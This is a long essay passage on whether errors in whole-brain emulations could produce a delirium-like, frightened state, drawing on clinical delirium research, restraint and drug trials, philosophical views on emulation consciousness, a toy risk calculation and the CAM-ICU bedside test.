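For liver failure, the evidence on mood is mostly the wording of the West Haven scale, which lists euphoria or anxiety in grade 1 and lethargy or apathy in grade 2. The scale gives no frequencies for these moods, and the adapted version in *Hepatic Encephalopathy* omits mood from both grades.

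Wernicke's encephalopathy, caused by a lack of vitamin B1, is known for making patients indifferent. *Wernicke encephalopathy*, a review, lists confusion, sleepiness and apathy among the usual mental changes, but not fear. *Behavioural disturbances as the clinical presentation of Wernicke Encephalopathy* (Mayor Sanabria, Bermejo Pastor and colleagues, 2022) reports that 82% of patients have mental changes, which range from slight memory problems, apathy or indifference to much more severe states. But the patient it describes, a 72-year-old man with a history of alcoholism, believed that people meant to harm him. The disease mainly damages a few regions deep in the brain, so it is a weaker parallel to an error that affects a whole emulation.

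Drugs that block the chemical signal acetylcholine can feel pleasant or frightening. *Misuse of Anticholinergic Medications* reports that some people take them for their euphoric effects, while overdoses can cause paranoia, hallucinations and delirium. Both kinds of effect depend on the dose. These reports can't show how a typical person would feel, because people who misuse a drug are more likely than others to have enjoyed it.

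These comparisons are all biased towards dramatic cases, because a terrified patient is easier to notice than a mildly contented one. Engel and Romano complained in *Delirium, A Syndrome of Cerebral Insufficiency* that doctors took most delirious patients for dull, stupid or uncooperative, and recognised an abnormal mental state only when behaviour or thinking was grossly deviant.

The patient may also matter more than the cause of the delirium. *A Study of Delirium*, an old case series in which most patients had typhoid, pneumonia or influenza, found no form of delirium peculiar to any of these diseases. It concluded that personality largely determines what a delirium is like. *A Clinical Update on Delirium* reports that mood can also change within seconds or minutes, so assigning a single mood to each cause is too simple.

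A global malfunction of the brain therefore doesn't seem to be inherently pleasant or unpleasant. Fear is still the most common emotion among hospital patients who remember being delirious, and pleasant episodes seem to be a minority. For an emulation, the kind of error would probably matter as much as its size. An error that resembled alcohol withdrawal would be more worrying than one that resembled a mild lack of oxygen.

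### What in the brain could cause the fear

One proposal is that the fear comes from the brain releasing too much noradrenaline, a chemical that rises when a person is alert or alarmed. Hansen and Rediske (2021), in *The Locus Coeruleus Noradrenaline System in Delirium*, suggest that high release leads to hyperactive delirium and low release to the hypoactive form. Their clearest evidence is a study of 19 patients in alcohol withdrawal, whose spinal fluid contained high levels of noradrenaline at first and normal levels later. There is evidence against this in hip-fracture patients, where those with delirium had less adrenaline, a closely related chemical, in their spinal fluid than those without it.

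Even in alcohol withdrawal, the measurements do not show whether noradrenaline causes the fear, because fear itself raises noradrenaline. Drug experiments help a little. Yohimbine, which increases the release of noradrenaline, can make people anxious and often triggers panic attacks in people prone to them. Dexmedetomidine has roughly the opposite effect, and Hansen and Rediske cite trials in which it made delirium less common. But dexmedetomidine is also a sedative, and a drug can prevent some cases of delirium without making the rest less frightening.

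Breitbart and colleagues found that hypoactive (quiet) patients who remembered their delirium were just as distressed as hyperactive ones. This is a harder problem for this theory, because if hypoactive delirium came from too little noradrenaline and fear from too much, quiet patients should be calm. Either many quiet patients have high noradrenaline, or something else can cause the fear.

Another possibility is that the brain's threat circuits keep working while the frontal regions that normally restrain them fail. The amygdala, a small structure deep in each side of the brain, responds strongly to possible threats. In a 2007 experiment, healthy volunteers went without sleep for about 35 hours and then looked at unpleasant pictures. Their amygdalas responded about 60% more strongly than those of rested volunteers, and amygdala activity was less closely correlated with activity in the frontal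 cortex. Most delirious patients also sleep badly, so something similar may happen in delirium, but the volunteers were not delirious.

The theory requires the frontal regions to fail earlier than the threat circuits. That is plausible if careful judgement depends on more connections than alarm does. But a severe enough disturbance should eventually weaken both, which might be why some patients become apathetic. Fear also does not always require the amygdala. In 2013, researchers gave air containing 35% carbon dioxide to three people who had lost their amygdalas to a rare disease. All three panicked, including one well known for hardly ever feeling afraid.

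Dopamine might contribute to the fear by making neutral events seem important. The psychiatrist Shitij Kapur proposed this as an explanation of psychosis in 2003. In his account, a person feels that a glance or a noise must mean something, looks for an explanation, and concludes that others are plotting against them. Hansen and Rediske suggest that noradrenaline could do something similar in delirium, but they do not test this.

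The main test in delirious patients is indirect. Jiang and Gunther note that only one of the placebo-controlled trials of haloperidol in intensive care directly examined symptoms such as agitation and hallucinations. In that trial, patients given haloperidol had less agitation and fewer intrusive memories, but not less post-traumatic stress disorder. They also received fewer benzodiazepines, which could account for some of the difference in memories.

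The dopamine theory explains why a nurse's glance might seem significant better than why the glance would seem hostile. People in a manic state can find hidden meaning everywhere and be delighted by it, so something else must make the meaning threatening. In a hospital, the patient's circumstances can easily do that.

Fear could also be a fairly reasonable response to a world that has become unpredictable. In a 2016 experiment in London, volunteers guessed whether a snake was hiding under a rock on a screen, and received a painful shock whenever there was a snake. They were most stressed when the chance of a shock was 50%, and less stressed when a shock was certain. A delirious patient who cannot remember the last minute or tell who is in the room constantly faces this kind of uncertainty.

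However, the volunteers knew that something painful might happen. Someone who is uncertain but does not expect pain may be curious, or busy with an imaginary task. For uncertainty to cause fear, a person must also notice that events no longer make sense, and the volunteers who failed to recognise their own lack of oxygen did not notice this. If this explanation is right, a moderately confused emulation could be more frightened than a severely confused one.

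These mechanisms probably combine. Too much noradrenaline could produce a sense of alarm, a false sense of importance could direct that alarm at a particular person, and poor memory could keep reassurance from lasting. There is little evidence for any of these mechanisms in delirium, and even less that they combine.

### The patient's surroundings

Some of what delirious patients fear is close to the truth. They may be in danger of dying, and strangers do put needles in them, take their clothes and stop them from leaving. Tietgen and colleagues' patients feared being left alone, being poisoned or losing their belongings. One refused to go to hospital, expecting doctors to remove a kidney. Another was sure they were in a death chamber and thought nobody wanted to say so.

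Confused patients take ordinary care as evidence of a threat, and their reactions can lead staff to give that care more forcefully. *A Clinical Update on Delirium* adds that patients with persecutory beliefs often keep quiet about them because they are frightened and guarded. Staff may then see only irritability or a refusal to take tablets, and have no chance to correct the belief.

Restraint seems to be especially frightening. Staff had physically restrained three of Tietgen and colleagues' patients, who remembered feeling intensely afraid and angry and begging to be released. One expected to go to jail for disobedience. AACN's account of ten intensive care patients also reports that restraint and feeling weak or helpless made the fear worse. *What does coercion in intensive care mean for patients and their relatives?* found that memories of coercion were generally frightening and still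 present six months later.

*The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* summarise interview studies in which other patients said they did not remember being tied down, or accepted it as a safety measure, though they also thought it violated their dignity. The guidelines rate the certainty of this evidence as low.

Pain and broken sleep presumably add to the distress, though it is hard to say how much. Only five of Tietgen and colleagues' 77 patients said staff had overlooked their pain or treated it poorly, but pain that staff knew about and treated could still have been frightening. Many of the patients also had poor information about their surroundings, since 58% had impaired vision and 29% had impaired hearing.

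Twelve patients mentioned small pieces of information that sometimes helped, such as the date on a printed menu or staff telling them which hospital they were in. Ten said that staff had been very important in overcoming the delirium, and eight said the same of relatives. As early as 1831, a prize dissertation also called *Delirium Tremens* warned that contradicting patients could drive them into a rage, and noted that a soothing manner sometimes won their confidence.

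### Trials that changed the surroundings or the drugs

Randomised trials could show whether better surroundings reduce patients' fear, which patients' memories can't show. But most trials measure the number of days of delirium and not how patients feel.

Critical Care Reviews' *R2D2-ICU* describes a recent trial in which 10 French intensive care units randomly assigned patients on ventilators to routine wrist straps or to straps only during severe agitation. Patients in the routine group spent an average of 15.8 hours a day in straps, compared with 1.9 hours in the other group. Delirium developed in 67.5% of the routine group and 62.2% of the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with less restraint did not need more sedatives, and about as many patients in each group pulled out their breathing tubes.

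Earlier observational studies had suggested a far larger effect. The Japanese guidelines combine ten of them and give an odds ratio of 0.09 for delirium in patients without restraint. If 67.5% of restrained patients become delirious, that ratio implies that only about 16% of unrestrained patients do, compared with 62.2% in the trial. The observational studies probably show a larger effect because staff restrain patients who are already delirious and agitated.

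But the trial did not formally measure what the patients experienced. Nearly 90% of them were comatose when it began, so many would have been unaware of the straps at first. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress were similar in the two groups after 90 days, but only 180 of the 396 patients completed that assessment. Straps could make delirium much more frightening without making it more common, and this trial would probably not have detected that effect.

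Drug trials have the same gap. *Pharmacological Management of Delirium in the Intensive Care Unit* compared usual care with a package of fewer benzodiazepines, fewer acetylcholine-blocking drugs and low-dose haloperidol in 351 delirious patients. Its main outcomes were the duration and severity of delirium, and others included death and length of stay. Researchers can measure more than this, even in patients on ventilators. *The Effect of Slow-tempo Music on Delirium/Coma-free Days* (2025), a trial of recorded music for older patients, also measured pain and anxiety.

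### How much of the fear comes from the brain

McCartney and colleagues made the best available comparison, between delirious and recovered patients in the same hospital. The top row of the table below shows how often they found distress in each group. An emulation in a delirium-like state with pleasant surroundings belongs in the bottom right cell, whose value is unknown.

| | Clear-headed | Delirious |
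|---|---|---|
| In hospital | 25% | 63% |
| In calm surroundings | Presumably low | Unknown |

If the effects of delirium and being in hospital add up, delirium accounts for 38 of the 63 percentage points, or about 60% of the distress. About 38% of delirious people would then be distressed even in calm surroundings. This estimate is very rough, partly because the recovered patients were also less ill.

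The effects may not be additive, either. If delirium is frightening mostly because it makes a hospital look like a prison, taking away the hospital could remove most of the fear, and the unknown figure would be close to zero. It could also be above 63%, because nurses and relatives reassure people in hospitals, and a confused person alone in a quiet room might be more frightened without them.

The closest thing to evidence about the unknown figure comes from volunteers in low-oxygen experiments, few of whom were anxious. But they were barely confused, they knew they were in an experiment, and they could stop. The soldiers at Edgewood were fully delirious without being ill, so a careful record of their moods would be more useful than more altitude studies.

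The malfunction alone would probably frighten some people, though probably not all. The best reason to think it would frighten some is the anxiety of alcohol withdrawal, which affects people who are neither confused nor in intensive care.

### Which causes of fear an emulation would have

An emulation would inherit some of these causes from the brain it copies, while others would depend on the body and surroundings its builders provide. The sorting below is an inference.

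| Cause of fear | Would an emulation have it? |
|---|---|
| Threat circuits with weak frontal control | By default |
| Events it cannot predict or explain | By default, if it is confused but still notices |
| The person's temperament and frightening memories | By default |
| Too much noradrenaline or dopamine | By default, if the model includes neuromodulators |
| Lack of sleep | By default, if the model becomes tired but its builders never let it sleep |
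| Being unable to move or speak | By default, unless it has a working body or another way to communicate |
| Pain and hunger for air | Mostly only with a simulated body |
| Noise, restraint and strangers | Only if its surroundings include them |
| Surgery, breathing tubes and danger from a bodily illness | Not at all |

Amputees often feel pain in a limb they no longer have, so an emulation without a simulated body might still feel pain. A simulated body could also cause fear without any real illness. If its carbon dioxide signal stuck at a high value, the emulation might feel that it was suffocating, even though it had no need to breathe.

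An emulation might start in alcohol or benzodiazepine withdrawal. The brain of someone who drinks heavily or takes benzodiazepines every day adapts to the drug, and a scan could preserve that adaptation without the drug itself. To prevent withdrawal, the emulation's builders would need to simulate the drug or correct for its absence.

An emulation could also believe it was in a hospital when it wasn't. Tietgen and colleagues found that patients' dream-like experiences sometimes drew on their own lives. If the person's last memories were of a hospital bed, a confused emulation could easily believe it was still there.

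### Little or incoherent sensory input

An emulation might receive almost no input because its builders have not yet connected a body or because the connection has failed. In the early 1950s, researchers at McGill University paid students to lie on a bed wearing translucent goggles and padded cuffs while listening to a constant hum. Most quit within a few days, and many had trouble thinking or saw things that were not there.

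Expectation explains part of this. In 1964 the psychologists Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe put volunteers in an ordinary, well-lit room for four hours. Those who had signed a worrying release form and had a "panic button" showed more of the supposed effects of sensory deprivation than those who believed they were a control group. Too little input can disturb a healthy brain, but it isn't always frightening. Many people pay to float in dark, silent tanks because they find it relaxing.

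Waking up during surgery while a drug paralyses the muscles is probably a closer comparison, since the patient didn't expect it and can't end it. A large audit of such cases in Britain and Ireland, published in 2014, found that paralysis was particularly distressing, often more so than pain. Patients who understood what was happening tended to cope better. An emulation without a body would also be unable to move or call out, and if it was confused as well, it might not retain an explanation that someone had given it beforehand.

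Incoherent sensory input could be worse than none. A volunteer floating in the dark has little to explain, but an emulation that felt a touch with nobody near it, or heard speech in fragments, would have plenty to build a false story from. Gallie's swimming pool and torturing nuns both seem to have come from real sensations. Even a perfect emulation of a healthy brain might become confused and frightened if its senses were wrong enough for long enough.

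## How far the comparison carries over to emulations

The argument for expecting a delirium-like state in a flawed emulation has four premises. It is an inference, since nobody seems to have published it in this form.

1. Some systemic errors would disturb an emulation in roughly the way that a drug, an illness or withdrawal disturbs a living brain.
2. A brain under such a disturbance often stays awake but becomes confused.
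3. People in that confused state are often distressed.
4. An emulation that resembled a disturbed human brain closely enough would have the same kind of experience.

If all four are true, a systemic error could leave an emulation confused and distressed. How often this would happen depends on which errors engineers make and how long they let the faulty emulations run.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is most plausible for errors that imitate a drug, such as leaving out the acetylcholine signal that scopolamine blocks. Arithmetic errors are harder to match to a drug or illness. Some brain models store numbers in 8 bits or fewer to save memory and power (Linssen and Koene, 2025, *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*). Suppose a program stores the strength of each synapse in 8 bits, which gives 255 equal steps between zero and the maximum, and always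 rounds down. The average synapse then loses half a step, or about 0.2% of the maximum. Strong synapses would hardly change, but those around 2% of the maximum would lose about a tenth of their strength on average. It is hard to think of a drug or illness that weakens only the weakest synapses throughout the brain.

The update step is an intermediate case. Linssen and Koene warn that too long a step makes neurons fire in artificial synchrony, which fades as the step gets shorter. Excess synchrony also occurs in sick brains, so the match is partial. Halving the step typically doubles the computing required, so a project short of money would have a reason to leave the step too long.

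The measurements of low blood sugar, cold and thin air support premise 2 well, but they don't show whether software errors would often fall within that range.

Premise 3 is true of hospital patients, but would probably hold less often for an emulation in pleasant surroundings.

Premise 4 is the most controversial. A forum essay, *Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare*, calls functionalism a crux for whether emulations matter morally. Functionalism is the view that a mind depends on how its parts work together, not on what they are made of. Even a functionalist might hesitate to say that a flawed emulation matters morally, because it does not work like the healthy brain it came from.

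A faulty emulation should be compared with a brain that has the same fault, not with a healthy one. An emulation that lacked muscarinic signalling but was otherwise accurate would work like the same person's brain after a large dose of scopolamine. A functionalist who thinks the drugged person is conscious should think the emulation is conscious too. If no human brain has ever worked the way the emulation does, as with the rounding error, the functionalist can only judge how similar the emulation is to a human brain.

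A well-known argument for functionalism is also slightly weaker here. In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers imagined replacing a person's neurons with chips that do exactly the same job. If this changed the person's experience, switching back and forth between a set of neurons and its replacement could make an apple look red, then blue, then red. The person would not notice, because the chips produce the same thoughts and reports as the neurons. Chalmers found it implausible that a rational, attentive person could miss such a change.

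A delirious person might well miss it. A defender of premise 4 can avoid the problem by starting with a healthy brain and an accurate emulation of it, then adding the same fault to both. If the two had the same experiences beforehand, it would be strange for the fault to end experience in only one of them.

### Could a flawed emulation be merely tipsy?

A commenter on the forum LessWrong suggested that small mistakes in an emulation's physics would probably amount to small changes in temperature or chemistry. The commenter added that an emulation as good as a "slightly feverish and drunk person" would still be impressive and useful.

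Human brains usually keep working through fevers, missed meals, sleepless nights and glasses of wine. They also vary in size, chemistry and age, so the range of settings compatible with a normal life cannot be extremely narrow. Healthy volunteers stayed conscious with very low blood sugar, and the crab's stomach rhythm survived a good deal of warming. If most errors in a finished emulation were the size of these disturbances, most flawed emulations would be fine or, at worst, slightly impaired mentally.

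This tolerance has limits. Small changes can have large effects near a transition, as a slight change in calcium did in the simulated rat cortex. Frail people also tolerate less than healthy ones. The first volunteers would probably be old or dying, since the scanning methods now under discussion destroy the brain.

Several small errors can also add up to a large one. Suppose that an emulation has 20 shared settings, that the error in each changes overall activity by 5%, and that the effects simply add. If the errors are independent and equally likely to raise or lower activity, the typical total is 5% × √20, or about 22%. If a shared cause, such as one faulty calibration, pushes them all in the same direction, the total is 100%. Linssen and Koene similarly warn that errors too subtle to matter individually could have large effects in combination.

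Duration also matters. Being mildly drunk for an evening can be enjoyable partly because it ends, but an emulation with a wrong constant would stay that way until somebody changed the constant.

### Would larger errors simply end experience?

The other optimistic view is that a badly flawed emulation would have nothing organised enough to suffer. Consciousness in people seems to need fairly specific conditions. It disappears in generalised convulsive seizures, under deep anaesthesia and in much of deep sleep, even though neurons keep firing in all three. Presumably, far more of a brain's possible settings produce noise, silence or one monotonous rhythm than produce a train of thought. A large random error would therefore usually leave an emulation unable to suffer, or nearly so.

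The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 emulation roadmap, takes a cautious version of this view in the Ars Technica interview *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*. He says that if an emulation's electrical activity did not look like the real animal's, that would suggest the simulation was not close at all. The equivalent of an epileptic seizure would also suggest there was probably no consciousness, he says, but it would be "getting closer to something that might be worrisome".

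The first of these tests would be falsely reassuring about delirium, because a delirious patient is conscious even though their EEG differs from a healthy person's. Researchers would have to compare an emulation with recordings from sick and drugged brains as well as healthy ones before concluding that it was not conscious. Seizures are not always reassuring either, because some stay in one part of the brain and leave the person aware. Intense fear is a fairly common symptom of seizures that begin near the amygdala.

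Dreams are another reason to doubt that a large chemical change across the whole brain necessarily ends experience. During REM sleep, when dreams are most vivid, the neurons that supply noradrenaline and serotonin to the brain almost stop firing, while acetylcholine stays high. People still have organised and sometimes terrifying experiences. But evolution has presumably shaped this change, and a programming mistake would have no such history.

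The two optimistic views are compatible, and both are probably right about many errors. Together they would rule out a delirium-like state only if every error too severe for an emulation to tolerate made it collapse. In patients, some disturbances are too severe for the brain to tolerate but not severe enough to cause collapse, and an optimist needs a reason to think that emulations would be different.

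### The view that small errors compound

Another LessWrong commenter, who said they had taken only an introductory neuroscience course, thought there would be no such gap because borderline cases were unlikely. The commenter argued that if every interaction between neurons were slightly wrong, the errors would compound, and the emulation's thinking would obviously not be human within minutes or even seconds. In a good enough emulation, they thought, negative feedback would suppress the errors, and nobody could tell it from the original.

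Errors in a chaotic system grow quickly. If a difference of one part in a million doubled every 50 milliseconds, it would reach full size after 20 doublings, or one second. The emulation would then soon behave differently from the original brain, but not necessarily abnormally. Similarly, a weather model with tiny errors can be wrong about whether it will rain in three weeks and still produce plausible weather. Its weather becomes implausible only if the modeller gets something wrong that affects the whole climate, such as the brightness of the sun. A systemic error in an emulation is like getting the sun's brightness wrong, and its effect may be a steady shift that does not grow.

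Feedback can also work only partially. The crab's rhythm lost only some of its spikes with warming, and delirious patients can be lucid in the morning and confused at night. The commenter thought such borderline cases unlikely.

The view that errors compound is more convincing for an emulation that learns. If faulty activity strengthens the wrong synapses, the errors become lasting changes in the emulated brain. Linssen and Koene think that running an emulation for a long time at too low a fidelity could damage it.

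In the same forum discussion, one participant compared a flawed emulation to a person with altered brain chemistry. The original commenter objected that drugs work within the brain's own rules, while a glitch could distort the rules themselves. The counterargument was that a mistake in a model of neurons would look just like a change in how neurons behave. This seems right for a wrong time constant or a missing receptor, but not for some numerical errors. Those errors might make an emulation behave like no human patient, and Linssen and Koene warn of mental disorders "not found in nature". Strange behaviour would make distress harder to recognise, but it would be poor evidence that the emulation felt none.

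### How emulations differ from patients

**Errors in software can be far larger than anything a living brain survives.** A misplaced decimal point can make every synapse ten times too strong, which has never happened in a patient, so delirium offers little guidance about such an emulation. Huge errors should mostly reduce the risk, since they are the most likely to end organised activity. Errors that are unusual in kind but moderate in effect are more worrying. In the Ars Technica interview, Sandberg suggests that software might be capable of "something even worse than suffering". That is speculation, but studies of patients cannot exclude it, because they cover only the states that human brains get into.

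**An emulation may lack the regulation that keeps patients in the confused range.** The body's own defences and intensive care stop many delirious patients from getting worse. If an emulation had no equivalent, a moderate error might push it straight through confusion into silence or a seizure.

But much of the regulation in a patient counteracts a process that is getting worse, such as a spreading infection. A wrong constant in a program does not get worse by itself, so an emulation might stay at the same level of confusion even without regulation. Illness also ends in recovery or death, while an emulation cannot die from lack of oxygen. The lack of regulation could therefore make confused emulations rarer but their confusion much longer.

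Delirium affects a brain that was working shortly before. Its circuits fit together, and the patient's memories, habits and expectations formed under normal conditions. A new emulation has no earlier period of working normally, so if its errors are bad enough, a better comparison might be with a brain that never developed properly.

This difference is smaller than it looks for an emulation built from a scan. Its wiring and any memories the scan captures come from a brain that did work, sometimes until shortly before the scan. The emulated person would remember life as normal up to their last memory, so they would have a sense of how the world ought to be and might notice that it was no longer that way. The objection is stronger if the scan has lost much of the wiring. Linssen and Koene point out that missed synapses could erase or distort memories, in which case the emulation might resemble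 someone with dementia more than someone with delirium alone.

**A simple model may not be conscious at all.** Few people think that the fly model feels anything. If the first human emulations were comparably crude, they might behave oddly without experiencing anything. This is probably the best reason not to worry about present models. However, the objection gets weaker as models become more detailed, and detail doesn't ensure accuracy. An emulation's level of detail is separate from the accuracy of its parameter values, and each added mechanism is one more thing to calibrate.

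Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, argues more specifically that a wiring diagram leaves out neuromodulators and hormones, which strongly affect mood and motivation. Without them, an upload might have no valence: nothing would feel good or bad to it, so it could not suffer even if its activity were badly scrambled. It might then also have no desires, and perhaps no beliefs, since on many theories beliefs require desires.

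There is very good evidence that neuromodulators change how people feel, but it doesn't show that people would feel nothing without them. Parkinson's disease destroys neurons that produce dopamine, and anxiety and depression are common in people with the disease. Drugs that block dopamine can cause akathisia, a restlessness that some patients find unbearable. Losing part of a chemical system can evidently make experience worse. Nobody has observed a person who lost all neuromodulators and stayed awake, so Mandelbaum could still be right about an emulation with none.

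If consciousness depended on the brain's biology, Premise 4 would be false for every emulation. Mandelbaum does not endorse that view, but he considers it a serious possibility. *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, a blog post replying to his paper, accepts that an emulation would feel compelled to believe it was conscious while everyone else remained unsure. Observers would have even less evidence about a delirious emulation, because it might not be able to answer coherently when asked.

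### What philosophers have said about flawed emulations

Sandberg comes closest to discussing the problem. In the abstract of *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), he calls the moral status of animal emulations uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with that of real animals. He was more direct about human emulations in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, saying that flawed early scans could lead to "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". According to the article, it might be wrong to switch these emulations off, and it is unclear whether scientists could store them and try to make a better version.

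Brain damage suggests a different problem from delirium. Damage is usually permanent and often local, and people with brain damage may be calm and have lives they value. A systemic error might be fixed by changing one number, which would greatly strengthen the case for storing the emulation and correcting it. Sandberg also told a 2013 conference that emulations might have "existences not worth experiencing" or be unable to express their wishes, according to io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*. That description would fit a severely delirious emulation, though he did not mention delirium.

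The same article quotes a 2003 passage by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger about the first conscious machines in general. Metzinger compares building them to deliberately engineering infants with cognitive and emotional deficits for research. He writes that the machines would have many such deficits, that "they would now also subjectively experience those deficits", and that nobody would represent them on an ethics committee.

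The comparison with infants assumes that early machines would be conscious enough to feel their faults. Metzinger does not show this, though delirium is some evidence for it. People also do not always experience a deficit as a deficit. Some delirious patients do not realize that anything is wrong with their thinking, and are instead upset by their delusions, such as the belief that they have been kidnapped.

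In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), Metzinger gave four conditions for suffering. A system must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, and have states with negative value that become part of that self-model. It must also be unable to recognise those states as products of its own mind, so they seem real. A frightened delirious patient appears to meet all four conditions, especially the last. Many delirious patients do not know that the figure by the bed is a hallucination, so they cannot distance themselves from it even a little. On Metzinger's account, confusion could make an emulation more capable of suffering in one respect. A very severe disturbance might instead break up the self-model and end the suffering.

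Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, reports that Metzinger, Sander Beckers and John Basl all worry about researchers creating artificial suffering by accident. Engineering errors could cause such suffering, and researchers might never find out because they could not tell what a system was experiencing. Chomanski sets this problem aside by assuming there are ways to prevent gratuitous or unknowable suffering. He focuses on how completely emulations would depend on the people who run them. He mostly considers emulations with the abilities of a typical adult, but a confused emulation would be even more dependent.

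In *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023) argue that mental functions are brain functions and that human brains are prone to mental disorder, so an emulation that successfully replicates the brain's functions must be prone to it too. They name flaws in construction as a second source of disorder but do not pursue it, and their main argument applies only to accurate emulations. If both sources are real, even a perfect emulation would carry some risk of disorder, and an imperfect one would carry more.

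### Tuning an emulation towards normal function

The way engineers work could make a delirium-like state more likely than the range of possible errors suggests. This is an inference that no published source seems to make.

Nobody will get every setting right at the first attempt. The wiring of the worm *C. elegans* has been available for decades, but scientists still have not emulated its brain activity, according to Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*. Another student, Jeffrey Brown, says there is no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means for an emulation. So a team would probably start with a version that was silent or had something like a seizure, then adjust and rerun it until it behaved normally. Shiu and colleagues set the strength of the fly's synapses in much the same way.

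If there is a confused range between silence and normal function, repeated revisions will take an emulation through it. A team that halves the total error with each revision will produce only one version with an error between 20% and 10%, while a team that cuts it by a tenth each time will produce six or seven. Engineers tend to make smaller changes as they get closer to their goal, so they would make their smallest changes while the emulation was awake but not yet coherent.

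The team would also keep confused emulations running for longer than silent ones. They would stop a silent emulation and look for the fault, since there is little else to learn from it. An emulation that opened its simulated eyes and mumbled would be a breakthrough, and they would record it, test it, copy it and show it to the project's funders. Linssen and Koene propose judging emulations with a large set of tests, including mazes, memory tasks and a task in which the subject keeps adding up numbers read aloud. A confused emulation would do badly on most of these, and finding that out could take hours.

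This could be wrong in several ways. Much of the tuning might happen in single neurons or small pieces of tissue, long before anyone ran a whole brain. Automated searches might run each version for only a fraction of a second, which is probably too short for fear to develop. A circuit with two stable states can also jump directly from silence to normal activity, as some of Brunel's networks could in principle, in which case no version would have activity between the two. A team that had practised on mice might also get its first human emulation nearly right.

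None of these precautions is fully reassuring. Judging by the simulated rat cortex, a team could tune every small piece correctly and still have to adjust the complete brain. Short runs would miss faults that take minutes to appear. Practising on mice first would put them through the same stages, and mice may be able to suffer too.

### A toy calculation

A simple model shows how the risk depends on the size of the errors, the width of the confused range and the running time. All its numbers are invented. Give each version of an emulation a single error score. It works normally if the score is within 10 points of zero in either direction, is confused between 10 and some upper limit *b*, and has no organised activity beyond *b*. If the scores follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation *s*, the share of versions that are confused is:

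*share confused = 2 × [Φ(b/s) − Φ(10/s)]*

Here *Φ(z)* is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

| Typical error *s* | Narrow range (10 to 15) | Medium range (10 to 20) | Wide range (10 to 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 27% | 31% |
| 20 | 16% | 30% | 48% |
| 50 | 8% | 15% | 29% |
| 100 | 4% | 8% | 16% |

Confusion is rare when errors are very small or very large, and most common when the typical error is about the same size as the thresholds. The width of the range hardly matters when errors are small, because few versions get beyond 10 points, but doubling it roughly doubles the risk when errors are large. If the field improves steadily, the risk would therefore rise before it falls.

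Running time can matter more than either of these. Of 1,000 versions with a typical error of 100 and the medium range, about 80 work normally, 79 are confused and 841 have no organised activity. If the team stops each of the 841 after a minute and studies each confused version for 10 hours, the 841 run for 14 hours in total and the confused versions for 790. Confused versions are 8% of the total but account for 98% of faulty versions' running time. If the typical error then falls to 20, about 300 of the next 1,000 versions are confused, and they run for 3,000 hours in total.

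If half of this confused time is distressing and there is a 50% chance that emulations can feel anything, the expected distress is 750 hours. That average is slightly misleading because either all the versions can feel or none can, so the true figure would be either 1,500 hours or zero.

These are hours of computer time, and the emulated person might experience far fewer or far more. If the emulation ran 300 times slower than a living brain, roughly as slow as the fly model is relative to a fly, the person would experience 5 hours in 1,500 hours of computer time. Linssen and Koene expect companies to compete on how fast their emulations run. At 100 times the speed of a living brain, the person would experience about 17 years in the same 1,500 hours.

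## Recognising and stopping a delirium-like state in an emulation

How long a confused emulation keeps running depends partly on how soon somebody notices the confusion. Hospitals have decades of experience detecting delirium and still miss many cases. Their methods also rely on things an emulation might lack, such as a hand to squeeze or relatives who know how the patient was last week.

### The bedside test

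The Confusion Assessment Method for the Intensive Care Unit (CAM-ICU) is the most extensively studied test for delirium in intensive care, according to the review *Delirium in the ICU*. Staff can use it even when a breathing tube stops the patient from speaking. It covers four features, and a patient counts as delirious if they have the first two and at least one of the others. The last column below is an inference.

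| Feature | How staff check it | What an emulation would need |
|---|---|---|
| Acute change or fluctuation | They compare the patient with their usual state and with the past day | A record of the original person's normal behaviour, or repeated tests |
| Inattention | They read out ten letters, and the patient squeezes a hand at every "A" | Working hearing and a way to respond |
| Altered alertness | They rate the patient on a scale from unrousable to combative | A body, or some other outward sign of alertness |
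| Disorganised thinking | They ask four yes-or-no questions, such as whether a stone floats, and give a simple command | An understanding of speech and a way to respond |

An emulation that had been equally confused since its first moment would show no change or fluctuation, so it could not test positive unless staff compared it with the original person. Faulty senses or movement could cause a false positive. If speech reached the emulation in fragments, or its simulated hand closed a few seconds late, it would fail the letter test even if it was paying attention.

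Cochrane's *How accurate is the CAM-ICU tool for the diagnosis of delirium* (2023) combined 25 studies with 2,817 patients. The CAM-ICU detected 78% of the patients whom experts considered delirious and correctly ruled out delirium in 95% of the others. If 40 of 100 patients were delirious, it would detect about 31, miss nine and wrongly flag three others.

Cochrane concludes that the test is most useful for ruling delirium out. In this example, however, a positive result is slightly more trustworthy than a negative one. Let *p* be the share of patients who are delirious, *s* the share of those whom the test detects, and *c* the share of the others whom it clears. The share of negative results that are wrong is:

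*p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c]*

| Share who are delirious | Negative results that are wrong | Positive results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 37% |
| 40% | 13% | 9% |
| 80% | 48% | 2% |

Confusion might be very common among the first emulations to wake up. If 80% of them were confused, and the test worked as well on them as it does on patients, nearly half of those that passed would be confused.

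The CAM-ICU might not work as well in an emulation, because its accuracy varies a great deal even in hospitals. *Delirium in the ICU* reports that it detected 93 to 100% of cases in an early study at one centre, 64 to 81% in later studies and only 47% in another. Van Eijk, Van den Boogaard and Slooter (2011), in *Delirium assessment in daily critical care with the CAM-ICU*, note that research nurses obtained the good results. Lin, Uchida and colleagues (2026), in *EEG spectral biomarkers of postoperative delirium in spinal surgery*, cite a study in which bedside nurses using the CAM-ICU found delirium in 21.3% of patients, while unstructured clinical assessment found it in 36.7%.

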